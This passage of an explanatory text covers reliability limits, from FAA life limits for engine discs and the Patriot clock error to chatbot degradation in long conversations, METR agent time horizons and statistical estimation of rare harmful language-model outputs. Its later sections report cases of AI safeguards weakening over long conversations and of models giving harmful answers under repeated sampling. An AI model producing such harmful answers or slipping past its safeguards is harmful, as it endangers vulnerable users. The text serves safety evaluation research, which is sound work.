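The blades of a jet engine sit on heavy spinning discs. If a disc bursts, its pieces can tear through the engine casing and into the aircraft. *Engine life-limited parts* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), therefore requires a life limit for each such part, expressed as a maximum number of flight cycles. A flight cycle is roughly one flight, from engine start to shutdown.

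The FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (2009) describes an acceptable way to work out the life limit. The manufacturer starts with a typical flight, including taxiing, take-off, climb, cruise and landing. From this it calculates the speeds, temperatures and stresses in each part of the disc, and checks the calculations against measurements on running engines. It then combines the stresses with fatigue test results to predict when a crack will appear.

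A disc's life limit is reached when a crack is about 0.76 mm long, well before the disc would burst. The limit is also based on an unusually weak disc, because the FAA sets it at the number of cycles at which one disc in 1,000 would have such a crack, or alternatively one in 740, which is three standard deviations below the average.

A manufacturer may also test complete discs, but it has to correct the results for the natural variation between discs and for differences between the test rig and a real engine. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that discs of one design crack after 60,000 cycles on average, and that three standard deviations below the average is a third of that, or 20,000. The FAA then reviews the manufacturer's methods and experience and assigns a "safety factor", which can leave the limit unchanged or reduce it substantially. With a factor of 1.25, the approved life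 is

$$\frac{60{,}000}{3 \times 1.25} = 16{,}000 \text{ cycles}.$$

If the manufacturer had tested only one disc, it would have to divide by more than 3, because that disc might have been stronger than average.

Airlines must retire every disc at 16,000 cycles, even though nearly all of them are still free of cracks. Nowlan and Heap found that a similar policy made little sense for whole engines. Discs are different because fatigue makes failure much more likely after a certain number of flights, and a single burst can destroy an aircraft. The FAA lets airlines lengthen the interval between engine overhauls if the engines have proved reliable in service, but those extensions do not apply to life-limited parts.

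The method historically assumed that discs leave the factory without flaws. In July 1989 a fan disc broke up in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa, killed 111 people, according to *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1990), the agency traced the break to a titanium defect known as hard alpha.

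In 2006, another disc burst in an American Airlines engine after 9,186 cycles, although its official life was 15,000. The FAA ordered inspections of similar discs from 6,900 cycles. AviationPros' *NTSB Issues Urgent Recommendations on Airliner Engine Failures* reports that the NTSB wanted inspections after 3,000, so that no disc would fly uninspected beyond the earliest age at which anyone had found a crack.

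In 2007 the FAA kept its existing method for setting life limits but added a second analysis that accounts for flaws. Manufacturers normally treat a flaw in a disc as a crack that grows from the first flight. They calculate how fast it would grow, how likely inspectors are to find it, and how often the disc would fail. If the risk is too high, they can improve the metal, inspect more often or shorten the life. They are not allowed to use the analysis to keep a disc in service beyond the original limit.

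The limit also depends on how the manufacturer makes the disc and how airlines use it. Once engineers have approved the production process, the factory cannot change it without their agreement. The manufacturer has to keep its description of a typical flight accurate for as long as the design is in use. If real flights are harder on the disc than predicted, the safe life gets shorter.

### The limit of validity for a whole aircraft

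No single part's age determines how long an airliner's structure can stay in service. Airlines inspect and repair the structure, and in theory they could keep it flying indefinitely. But the FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) points out that old aircraft need more maintenance than young ones, and that engineers can plan that maintenance only from what they know so far.

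In an accident in April 1988, many small cracks along a joint in an ageing airliner's fuselage linked up quickly and destroyed a large section of it. The cracks had grown unnoticed, although engineers had expected any serious cracking to be obvious, either to inspectors or because the cabin would lose pressure. The FAA calls this kind of cracking *widespread fatigue damage* once the structure no longer has its required strength.

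The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) introduced a *limit of validity* for the engineering data that supports an aircraft's structural maintenance program. The manufacturer has to show that widespread fatigue damage will not occur before the limit, and no airline may fly the aircraft past it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) states the limit as a total number of flight cycles, flight hours or both. For existing aircraft, the rule covers large passenger jets and other turbine-powered transport aircraft above 75,000 pounds (34 tonnes).

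To set the limit, a manufacturer starts with a provisional figure and lists the structures where many similar parts carry similar loads, such as long rows of rivets. It then estimates when each structure would develop widespread damage. The evidence must include analysis and tests, which may load a complete airframe repeatedly to simulate flights. Where they can, engineers also use service records and take apart old aircraft to look for hidden cracks.

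Suppose this work suggests that half the fleet would have widespread damage in one fuselage joint by 120,000 flights. As an example, the FAA divides such a figure by 2 if inspections can reliably find the cracks, and by 3 if they can't. The airline would have to reinforce or replace the joint by 60,000 flights in the first case and 40,000 in the second. The manufacturer could set the limit of validity at 75,000 flights and require this work, or set it below 40,000 and avoid it. Both limits could be valid, and the FAA accepts that cost may influence the choice.

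A new type of aircraft can enter service before its fatigue test is finished. Until then, each aircraft is limited to half the number of cycles completed on the test airframe. If the test has reached 30,000 simulated flights, no aircraft of that type may fly more than 15,000. The manufacturer can raise the limit as the test continues.

Anyone, including an airline, may apply to extend a limit. The applicant needs the same kind of evidence as for the original limit, and can seek the extension for only some of the aircraft. The FAA suggests allowing enough time for further full-scale testing, for example four years. It treats the extension as a major change to the aircraft's design, even if the structure stays the same. If the longer limit depends on extra inspections or new parts, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended limit of validity* requires the applicant to document them as airworthiness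 limitations, which airlines must follow.

An aircraft that reaches its limit of validity has to stop flying, even if it is still sound, because nobody has shown that its maintenance programme will keep it safe beyond that point. The limit therefore reflects both wear and the amount of use that the evidence supports.

### What makes these limits sound

Engineers can set these limits because they understand what causes the failure, including how fatigue cracks start and grow and which chemical reactions damage a chip. When they are mistaken about the cause, the calculation can be badly wrong, as it was for the LEDs at 130°C and for discs with hidden flaws.

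Hardware testers can also measure the stress. They can measure temperature both in the laboratory and in use, and airlines count flights. The US engine rule, as quoted by the AIA, a trade association for aerospace companies, requires loads, materials and operating conditions to be "sufficiently well known and predictable". To speed up a learned model's failures with harder inputs, testers need a comparable scale of difficulty.

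Finally, the relation between stress and life has to stay the same after the test. A disc made next year will resist fatigue much like the one in the laboratory, provided the factory keeps to the approved alloy and process. Limits on how long software may run before a restart likewise hold only if the program keeps degrading at the measured rate. For a filter, this relation changes when its owner retrains it or attackers find a new way past it.

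## Failure reports: software and chatbots that degrade with uninterrupted use

A program can degrade as it runs, although its stored code does not age like an engine disc. Some programs fail after counting, keeping data in memory and rounding numbers for long enough. Engineers have sometimes discovered such limits only after the software went into service, and in one case after people had died.

### The missile battery at Dhahran

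On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery guarding the air base there did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran.

When a Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where the missile would be a moment later and looked only in that part of the sky. The prediction depended on the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. The computer converted this count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the clock lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every count. The search area drifted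 away from the target in proportion to the accumulated error.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army had enough data two weeks before the attack to work out a limit on continuous use. On 11 February it received Israeli recordings in which the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit was $8 \times 50/20 = 20$ hours. Nobody at the Army did this calculation. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch.

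The Army corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February 1991. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the radar's search area, but did not say how long that was. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud struck, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

Restarting the system reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting it every eight hours would have kept the shift to 20% and left the system offline for at most 0.3% of the time.

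The error would have mattered less in the Patriot's intended use. Its designers expected it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in Saudi Arabia it stayed put and ran for days. US commanders decided against attaching data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, so without the Israeli recordings the Army might have had no warning.

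### Aircraft that need a regular power cut

Boeing found a similar limit in the 787 through laboratory testing. Four control units manage the generators on the aircraft's engines, and each has a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into failsafe mode. According to the FAA's order to airlines, published in the Federal Register (2015), if all four units were switched on together, they would all enter failsafe mode at the same time. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, even in mid-flight, and the crew could lose control.

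The order does not describe the counter, but the figure of 248 days matches a common design. A signed 32-bit number overflows at $2^{31}$. If it counts hundredths of a second, that happens after

$$\frac{2^{31}}{100 \times 86{,}400} \approx 248.6 \text{ days}.$$

Having four units gives no protection against this fault, because all four run the same software and have been on for the same time. This is the extreme case of the shared causes that limited the protection from having two pipeline valves. A proof test would not have helped either, since a unit tested on day 247 works perfectly. Switching the units on at different times would at least have spread out the failures.

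The FAA required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. That is slightly less than half the time to overflow, so an aircraft that missed one power-down would still have been within the limit. Each power-down took an hour of work and cost about $85. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the power-downs with new software for the control units.

The Airbus A350 had a much shorter limit. Some of its electronic systems had lost communication, and *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2017), an order from the European aviation regulator EASA, warned that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power. FlightGlobal reported that airlines had to turn the power off and on again on the ground before then. EASA's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2019) exempted aircraft that Airbus had built with two modifications.

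In all three cases, engineers could express the limit in hours or days because they knew what was accumulating. The restart limit was needed only until the manufacturer corrected the software.

### How often to restart

Computer scientists call this kind of decline *software ageing*. Besides counters and rounding errors, a common cause is a *memory leak*, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it. If a server has 8,000 megabytes free and loses 2 with every request (invented numbers), it runs out after 4,000 requests, whether they take an hour or a month.

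With a leak like this or the 787's counter, the owner can restart well before the limit. Many programs fail less predictably and become more likely to crash the longer they run. The owner then has to balance the time lost to restarts against the time lost to crashes.

Suppose the failure rate starts at zero after each restart and rises steadily, so that after $t$ hours it is $at$. Over an interval of $T$ hours, the expected number of failures is about $aT^2/2$, as long as failures are rare. If each failure puts the program out of action for $c$ hours and each planned restart for $r$ hours, the share of time lost is roughly

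$$\frac{r}{T} + \frac{acT}{2}.$$

Frequent restarts make the first term large, and rare ones make the second term large. The total is smallest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{ac}}.$$

For example, suppose a restart takes three minutes, a crash loses four hours, and the failure rate rises by 0.00001 per hour for each hour of running. The best interval between restarts is then 50 hours, which loses 0.2% of the time. Restarting every 10 hours would lose 0.5%, and restarting weekly would lose nearly 0.4%.

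If the failure rate doesn't rise with running time, the second term becomes a constant and restarts only waste time. The owner therefore needs to know whether failures become more frequent as a run goes on. A count of failures can't show this, so the records must include how long the program had been running before each one.

The formula also treats all lost hours alike, which may be wrong for a safety layer. A Patriot crew would rather lose 90 seconds at a quiet time it chooses than a minute during an attack.

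### What builds up in a conversation

A chatbot's weights stay the same during a conversation, but its input grows. The model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. An early mistake can therefore affect every later reply, and starting a new conversation removes the mistake from the input.

Microsoft imposed a limit of this sort in February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot gave strange and hostile replies in some long conversations. It allowed five turns per conversation (a turn is one question and one reply) and 50 turns per day. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and that most people found their answer within five turns. So it chose five at least as much to avoid inconveniencing users as to match the point where the model went wrong. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and kept raising it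 afterwards.

Longer conversations later became normal, but the problem persisted. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. It said, for example, that the model might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. That October, OpenAI estimated that its newer models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. The estimate is the company's own, and a single percentage does not show how reliability changes between the tenth message and the hundredth.

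Conversation length may not be the main cause of the degradation. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete task instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got everything at once. But when they put all the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions. Performance also fell in conversations of only two turns. The models tended to guess at an answer before they had all the information, and then build on that guess.

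This failure looks different from the Patriot's clock error, which grew by the same amount every hour. A limit of 20 turns would do little about a mistake that usually happens in the first few. It would help more to start a new conversation with all the useful information from the old one in a single message, leaving out the model's guesses.

### Agents that work through many steps

AI agents accumulate even more, because each action changes the files or web pages they act on next. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an average reliability of 61% per step and projects that agents would complete 42% of 8-step tasks, 30% of 30-step tasks and 24% of 100-step tasks. The paper also concludes that the failure rate accelerates as agents go on, and recommends planning for lower completion rates than it projects.

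An agent that succeeds at each step with probability 0.61 would complete 8 steps with probability $0.61^8$, or about 0.02, so these projections cannot describe a single such agent. Figures like 0.42 and 0.24 could come from averaging over very different cases, in which about a quarter almost never fail and many of the others fail immediately. The average would then fall steeply at first and flatten out, even if no individual agent became more reliable over time. The projections are therefore a poor guide to how long any one agent can be left to work.

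The same ambiguity affects the best-known measurements of AI agents, which come from the research organisation METR. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate against that time. The *50% horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the *80% horizon* is where it crosses 80%.

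The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a human, not how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human. METR compares success on different tasks, some short and some long, and doesn't observe one agent working on the same task for longer and longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, like a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. If its 50% horizon is $T_{50}$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

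$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work then has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. One possible reason is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

If Ord's model were right, restarting the agent between the two days would not help, just as replacing an old part does not help when its failure rate is constant. Checking the first day's work could still help, because someone could redo the work if it had gone wrong.

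The model also predicts how the two horizons should compare:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.322.$$

METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data were. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper Ord was analysing, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The resulting ratios of 0.17 to 0.25 are all below the prediction.

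Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from what a constant failure rate would predict. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures from the original task collection as 27 minutes for the 80% horizon and 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

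One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in reliability engineering:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, rises over time if $\kappa$ is above 1, and falls if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord stopped assuming a constant rate because of these results.

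Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord. A $\kappa$ much lower than those of other models would have explained its unusual ratio, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus was similar to the others. A Weibull curve through both of METR's figures for Opus would need a $\kappa$ of about 0.48.

But the failure rate across the whole curve can fall even if no agent improves during a task. Tasks of the same length can be easier or harder for an AI, and mixing them produces the same decline. Ord had already pointed this out in a footnote to his first paper.

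Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of tasks are easy for an agent and 40% are hard. The agent fails at a constant rate on both, with a half-life of 20 hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones. With $t$ in minutes, its overall success rate is

$$S(t) = 0.6 \times 2^{-t/1200} + 0.4 \times 2^{-t/30}.$$

This gives a success rate of about 80% at 27 minutes and about 51% at 4 hours 49 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures for Opus. The agent fails most hard tasks longer than half an hour, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones. The overall failure rate drops to about a sixth of its starting value over the first two hours, although the rate for each type of task stays constant.

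METR's results give some support to this explanation. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on only the remaining third. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) also found that tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty for AI models.

The ratio also depends on the type of curve METR fits. METR assumes that success follows

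$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls with task length. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives a ratio of $4^{-1/\beta}$. For Opus, 0.09 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.58, which is a very flat curve. METR did not obtain the 80% horizon by counting how often Opus solved 27-minute tasks. It read the figure off a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so a few failures on very short tasks, or successes on very long ones, can flatten the curve and lower the ratio.

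The two horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) gives 1 hour 49 minutes as the lower end of the 95% range for Opus's 50% horizon, and if that were the true value, 27 minutes would give a ratio of 0.25. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Many task lengths are also estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that humans had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's enlarged collection.

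Analysts disagree even more about the 80% horizon. A METR researcher who commented on Moss's post gave METR's figure on the newer tasks as 42 minutes for a model he believed was Opus 4.5. Moss estimated about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. A statistician working with METR said his model gave about twice METR's values for recent models. He thought the difference might come from how Moss treated tasks whose lengths were only estimated.

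Even an 80% success rate is often too low when deciding how long a task to give an agent without checking its work, and the available data provide very little information about higher rates. The table compares four curves for an agent whose 50% horizon is about five hours. The last three roughly fit both of METR's figures for Opus.

| Assumption about failures | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
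| Constant rate, equally difficult tasks | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Constant rates, easy and hard tasks mixed as above | 28 minutes | 1 minute |
| METR's curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

The figures in the last column were not measured. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the existing data about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart at very low failure rates could take more than 10,000 tasks.

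### What repeated attempts can reveal

Testing agents on more tasks would still not show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any curve of METR's type with a ratio of 0.25 or less, and so can a mixture of rates that rise during each task. The curve for Opus is therefore compatible with an agent that gets better, stays the same or gets worse as it works.

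Running each task more than once provides the missing information. In the invented mixture, the agent succeeds on 80% of 27-minute tasks. If these tasks were all equally hard, two independent attempts at the same task would both succeed 65% of the time. With the mixture, both succeed 70% of the time, because an agent that succeeds once is probably working on an easy task.

The size of this effect depends on how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two attempts at a task of length $t$ both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a task of length $2t$ succeeds. In the example, one attempt at a 54-minute task also succeeds 70% of the time. If the failure rate rises during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than $2t$, and if the rate falls, it is longer.

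Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, about 42,000 from the original collection and 24,000 from the enlarged one. None of the main analyses found clear evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For the five leading models in the original data, pairs of runs from different batches suggested that the rate rises. The result was weaker in the enlarged collection, where three of the five models that could be tested this way showed a rise. In an analysis limited to tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed a rise.

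The test has weaknesses that the data cannot resolve. It assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If runs succeed or fail together for some other reason, such as a shared technical problem, the failure rate can appear to rise when it doesn't. Even a real rise might only mean that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a human.

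To tell these possibilities apart, Ruiqi Zhao proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping it at different points, and repeating each version. The results would show whether agents need a restart interval. Clearing the conversation at the right moment should help if failures become more frequent because mistakes accumulate in it, but if long tasks are simply harder, a restart would only make the agent lose its notes.

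## Accelerated tests of learned systems

A filter that receives twenty dangerous requests a day handles about 7,300 a year. A computer could put that many test requests through it in about an hour, so the owner could probably run ten years' worth overnight. Whether this would justify a ten-year interval between reassessments depends on how closely the test requests resemble those of the next ten years.

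In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) proposed accelerating tests of AI systems by running them more often, injecting errors into them, or giving them harder inputs, such as noisy data or environments that the training data did not cover. They left out accelerated ageing because software usually does not age.

### What takes the place of the physical model

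Engineers who test a chip at 125°C use the Arrhenius formula to calculate its life at 55°C. AI testers have no such formula, so they need another way to relate accelerated test results to normal use.

Running more cases per hour requires the fewest assumptions. Testers only have to assume that the chance of failure in each case does not depend on how fast the cases arrive. This is true of a frozen filter that treats every request separately, because running it faster does not change its weights. Hong and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers 200 miles a day instead of 20. But the cases have to be new and sampled from real use, because repeating a request to a deterministic filter only produces the same result.

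*Error injection* means deliberately corrupting the system, for example by flipping bits in the computer's memory, and counting how often the output goes wrong. To convert that count into a failure rate, testers need to know how often such errors happen in service. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 200 of 10,000 injected errors cause a wrong output, and that the hardware suffers one such error every 1,000 hours. The failure rate from this cause is then 0.02/1,000 per hour, or 2 failures per 100,000 hours.

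Testers who use harder inputs need to know how common those inputs are. Hong and colleagues mention identical twins as a severe test of face recognition. If a phone unlocks for its owner's twin 30% of the time, and one in 10,000 attempts by people other than the owner comes from a twin, twins add only 0.00003 to the phone's probability of failure on demand (pfd).

Testers could try to avoid this counting by treating difficulty like temperature. They might measure the error rate on photographs at several levels of heavy blur, then extend the curve down to the slight blur of normal use. But no known law fixes the shape of that curve, and the choice of shape can change the estimate enormously, as it did for the 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. Hong and colleagues call modelling the acceleration factor the key step but do not supply a model.

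### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* does not require such a curve. Testers sample dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Take again the invented filter, which misses 1% of plain-English requests (95% of the total) and 40% of coded ones (5%).

1. The testers choose a different mix, say half plain and half coded.
2. They run 1,000 requests and find 5 misses among the 500 plain ones and 200 among the 500 coded ones.
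3. They give each request a weight, which is the share of its kind in real use divided by the share in the test. A plain request gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and a coded one gets 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.
4. They add up the weights of the missed requests and divide by the total number of requests:

$$\frac{5 \times 1.9 + 200 \times 0.1}{1{,}000} = 0.0295.$$

This is the filter's true pfd. Without the weights, the miss rate would appear to be 20.5%.

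The owner can reuse these results when traffic changes, as long as the miss rate for each kind of request stays the same. For example, if the share of coded requests rises to 20%, the weights become 1.6 and 0.4, and the same 205 misses give a pfd of 0.088.

The method saves the most work when failures are very rare. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and testers want to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. In $n$ ordinary trials they expect $np$ events, and this count typically varies by about $\sqrt{np}$, so the relative error is

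$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

If an event occurs once in a million trials, estimating its probability with an error of 10% requires 100 events, which takes about 100 million trials. If testers alter the trials so that the event occurs in 1% of them, and every occurrence has the same weight of 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, they still need about 100 events but can get them from about 10,000 trials. If the weights are unequal, a few large ones can dominate the estimate, and the testers need more trials.

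### Failures that the altered test misses

Weighting the trials cannot correct for a failure that never occurs in them. Suppose the one-in-a-million event has a second cause that is just as common, so the true probability is two in a million. If the altered trials never include the second cause, the testers will report one in a million with an error of 10%. Running ten times as many trials would reduce the reported error to about 3%, but the estimate would still be half the true value.

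*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the altered test to have some chance of producing every output the original system could produce. In practice, a tiny chance may not be enough. Suppose the second cause turns up in one altered trial in a million, as often as in normal use. About 99% of tests with 10,000 trials will contain no such failure and will estimate the risk at about one in a million. Nearly all the others will contain one such failure, with a weight of 1, and will estimate the risk at about 101 in a million. The average over many tests is the correct two in a million, but a company that runs the test once will probably underestimate the risk by half.

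### Speeding up driving tests

These methods suit driverless cars, because ordinary driving might take millions or billions of miles to show that a car is safe. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, describes an approach in which researchers removed the long stretches of driving data where everyone behaves as expected and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. They used the remaining data to train the simulated vehicles around the car under test, so that the car would meet such moments more often.

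The researchers tried this with a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic. The method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At the lower figure, one day of testing is equivalent to almost three years of simulated ordinary driving. But the test covers only the traffic that the researchers modelled. If the model left out electric scooters and they later become common in a city, the test provides no evidence about how the car handles them.

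Many developers test their cars in dangerous situations they have chosen, without weighting the results. In such *scenario-based testing*, a developer might run thousands of simulated near-collisions and fix whatever goes wrong. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that this method gives no clear rule for when to stop testing. A developer may have covered every scenario on a list and still not know the chance of a crash on the next trip.

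Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the common faults first, whereas much of the effort in a search for unusual scenarios may go to rare ones.

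Simulated tests can also give different results from real ones. Hong and colleagues cite a comparison in which 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on a test track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The other 6.7% were safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to demonstrate a very low crash rate by simulation.

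Scenario tests can support an estimate of reliability if testers know how often each scenario occurs on the road, and Zhao and colleagues do not conclude that ordinary driving is always better than such tests. Importance sampling needs the same frequencies for its weights.

### Rare answers from language models

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so testers have to consider both which questions people will ask and how the model might answer each one.

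Angell and colleagues gave five small language models 313 harmful requests without using tricks to get past the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test with one answer per request would not have shown the difference between the two models.

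Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. The researchers reduced it by sampling from an altered copy of the model that was more likely to give harmful answers, then weighting the results. Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. Testers can calculate these weights exactly because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give. Nobody can calculate weights this way for road traffic or users' requests.

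The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This reduction is much smaller than the factor of 10,000 in the idealised example, but it let the researchers estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked the estimates against only 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers per request, so the comparison provides little evidence about much rarer failures.

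Creating a good altered copy may also be difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for sampling rare model behaviours and finds that no earlier training method beats a simple baseline, which collects examples of the behaviour from the original model and trains a copy on them. Developers can't use this baseline for a failure they have never seen.

A good estimate for one request may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To estimate the risk in service, a developer also has to consider the range of requests people will send.

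### Forecasting the most dangerous request

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave when it received many more requests than its developers had tested. They started with the chance that each request leads to a particular harmful answer. A developer who samples one answer to each of 1,000 requests may see no harmful answers, even though some requests are more likely than others to produce one.

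Let $Q(n)$ be the chance that only one request in $n$ exceeds. It is roughly what the most dangerous of $n$ requests will have. Jones and colleagues assumed that for large $n$ it follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants that they estimated from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. They based this on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with record floods.

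Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a test of 1,000 requests gives $Q(100) = 10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000) = 10^{-5}$. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 5, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by 5/6.

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
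| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |

The total risk can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If a model receives 100,000 requests and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all the combinations of test and deployment size they tried, the average error for the most dangerous request was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

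Most of the method's advantage came from using only the most dangerous requests. For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the requests, with their chances on a logarithmic scale. In estimating the share of requests that would exceed a given level of danger, the first method was wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. As with the metal springs, the choice of curve mattered most far beyond the data.

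Jones and colleagues checked deployments that were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while popular chatbots receive billions of requests a day. They also assumed that requests after release would be of the same kind as those in the test. Their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model, though real ones might.

### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic requests come from people who already use the product. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such requests to forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on users'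 conversations with the new model to test the forecasts.

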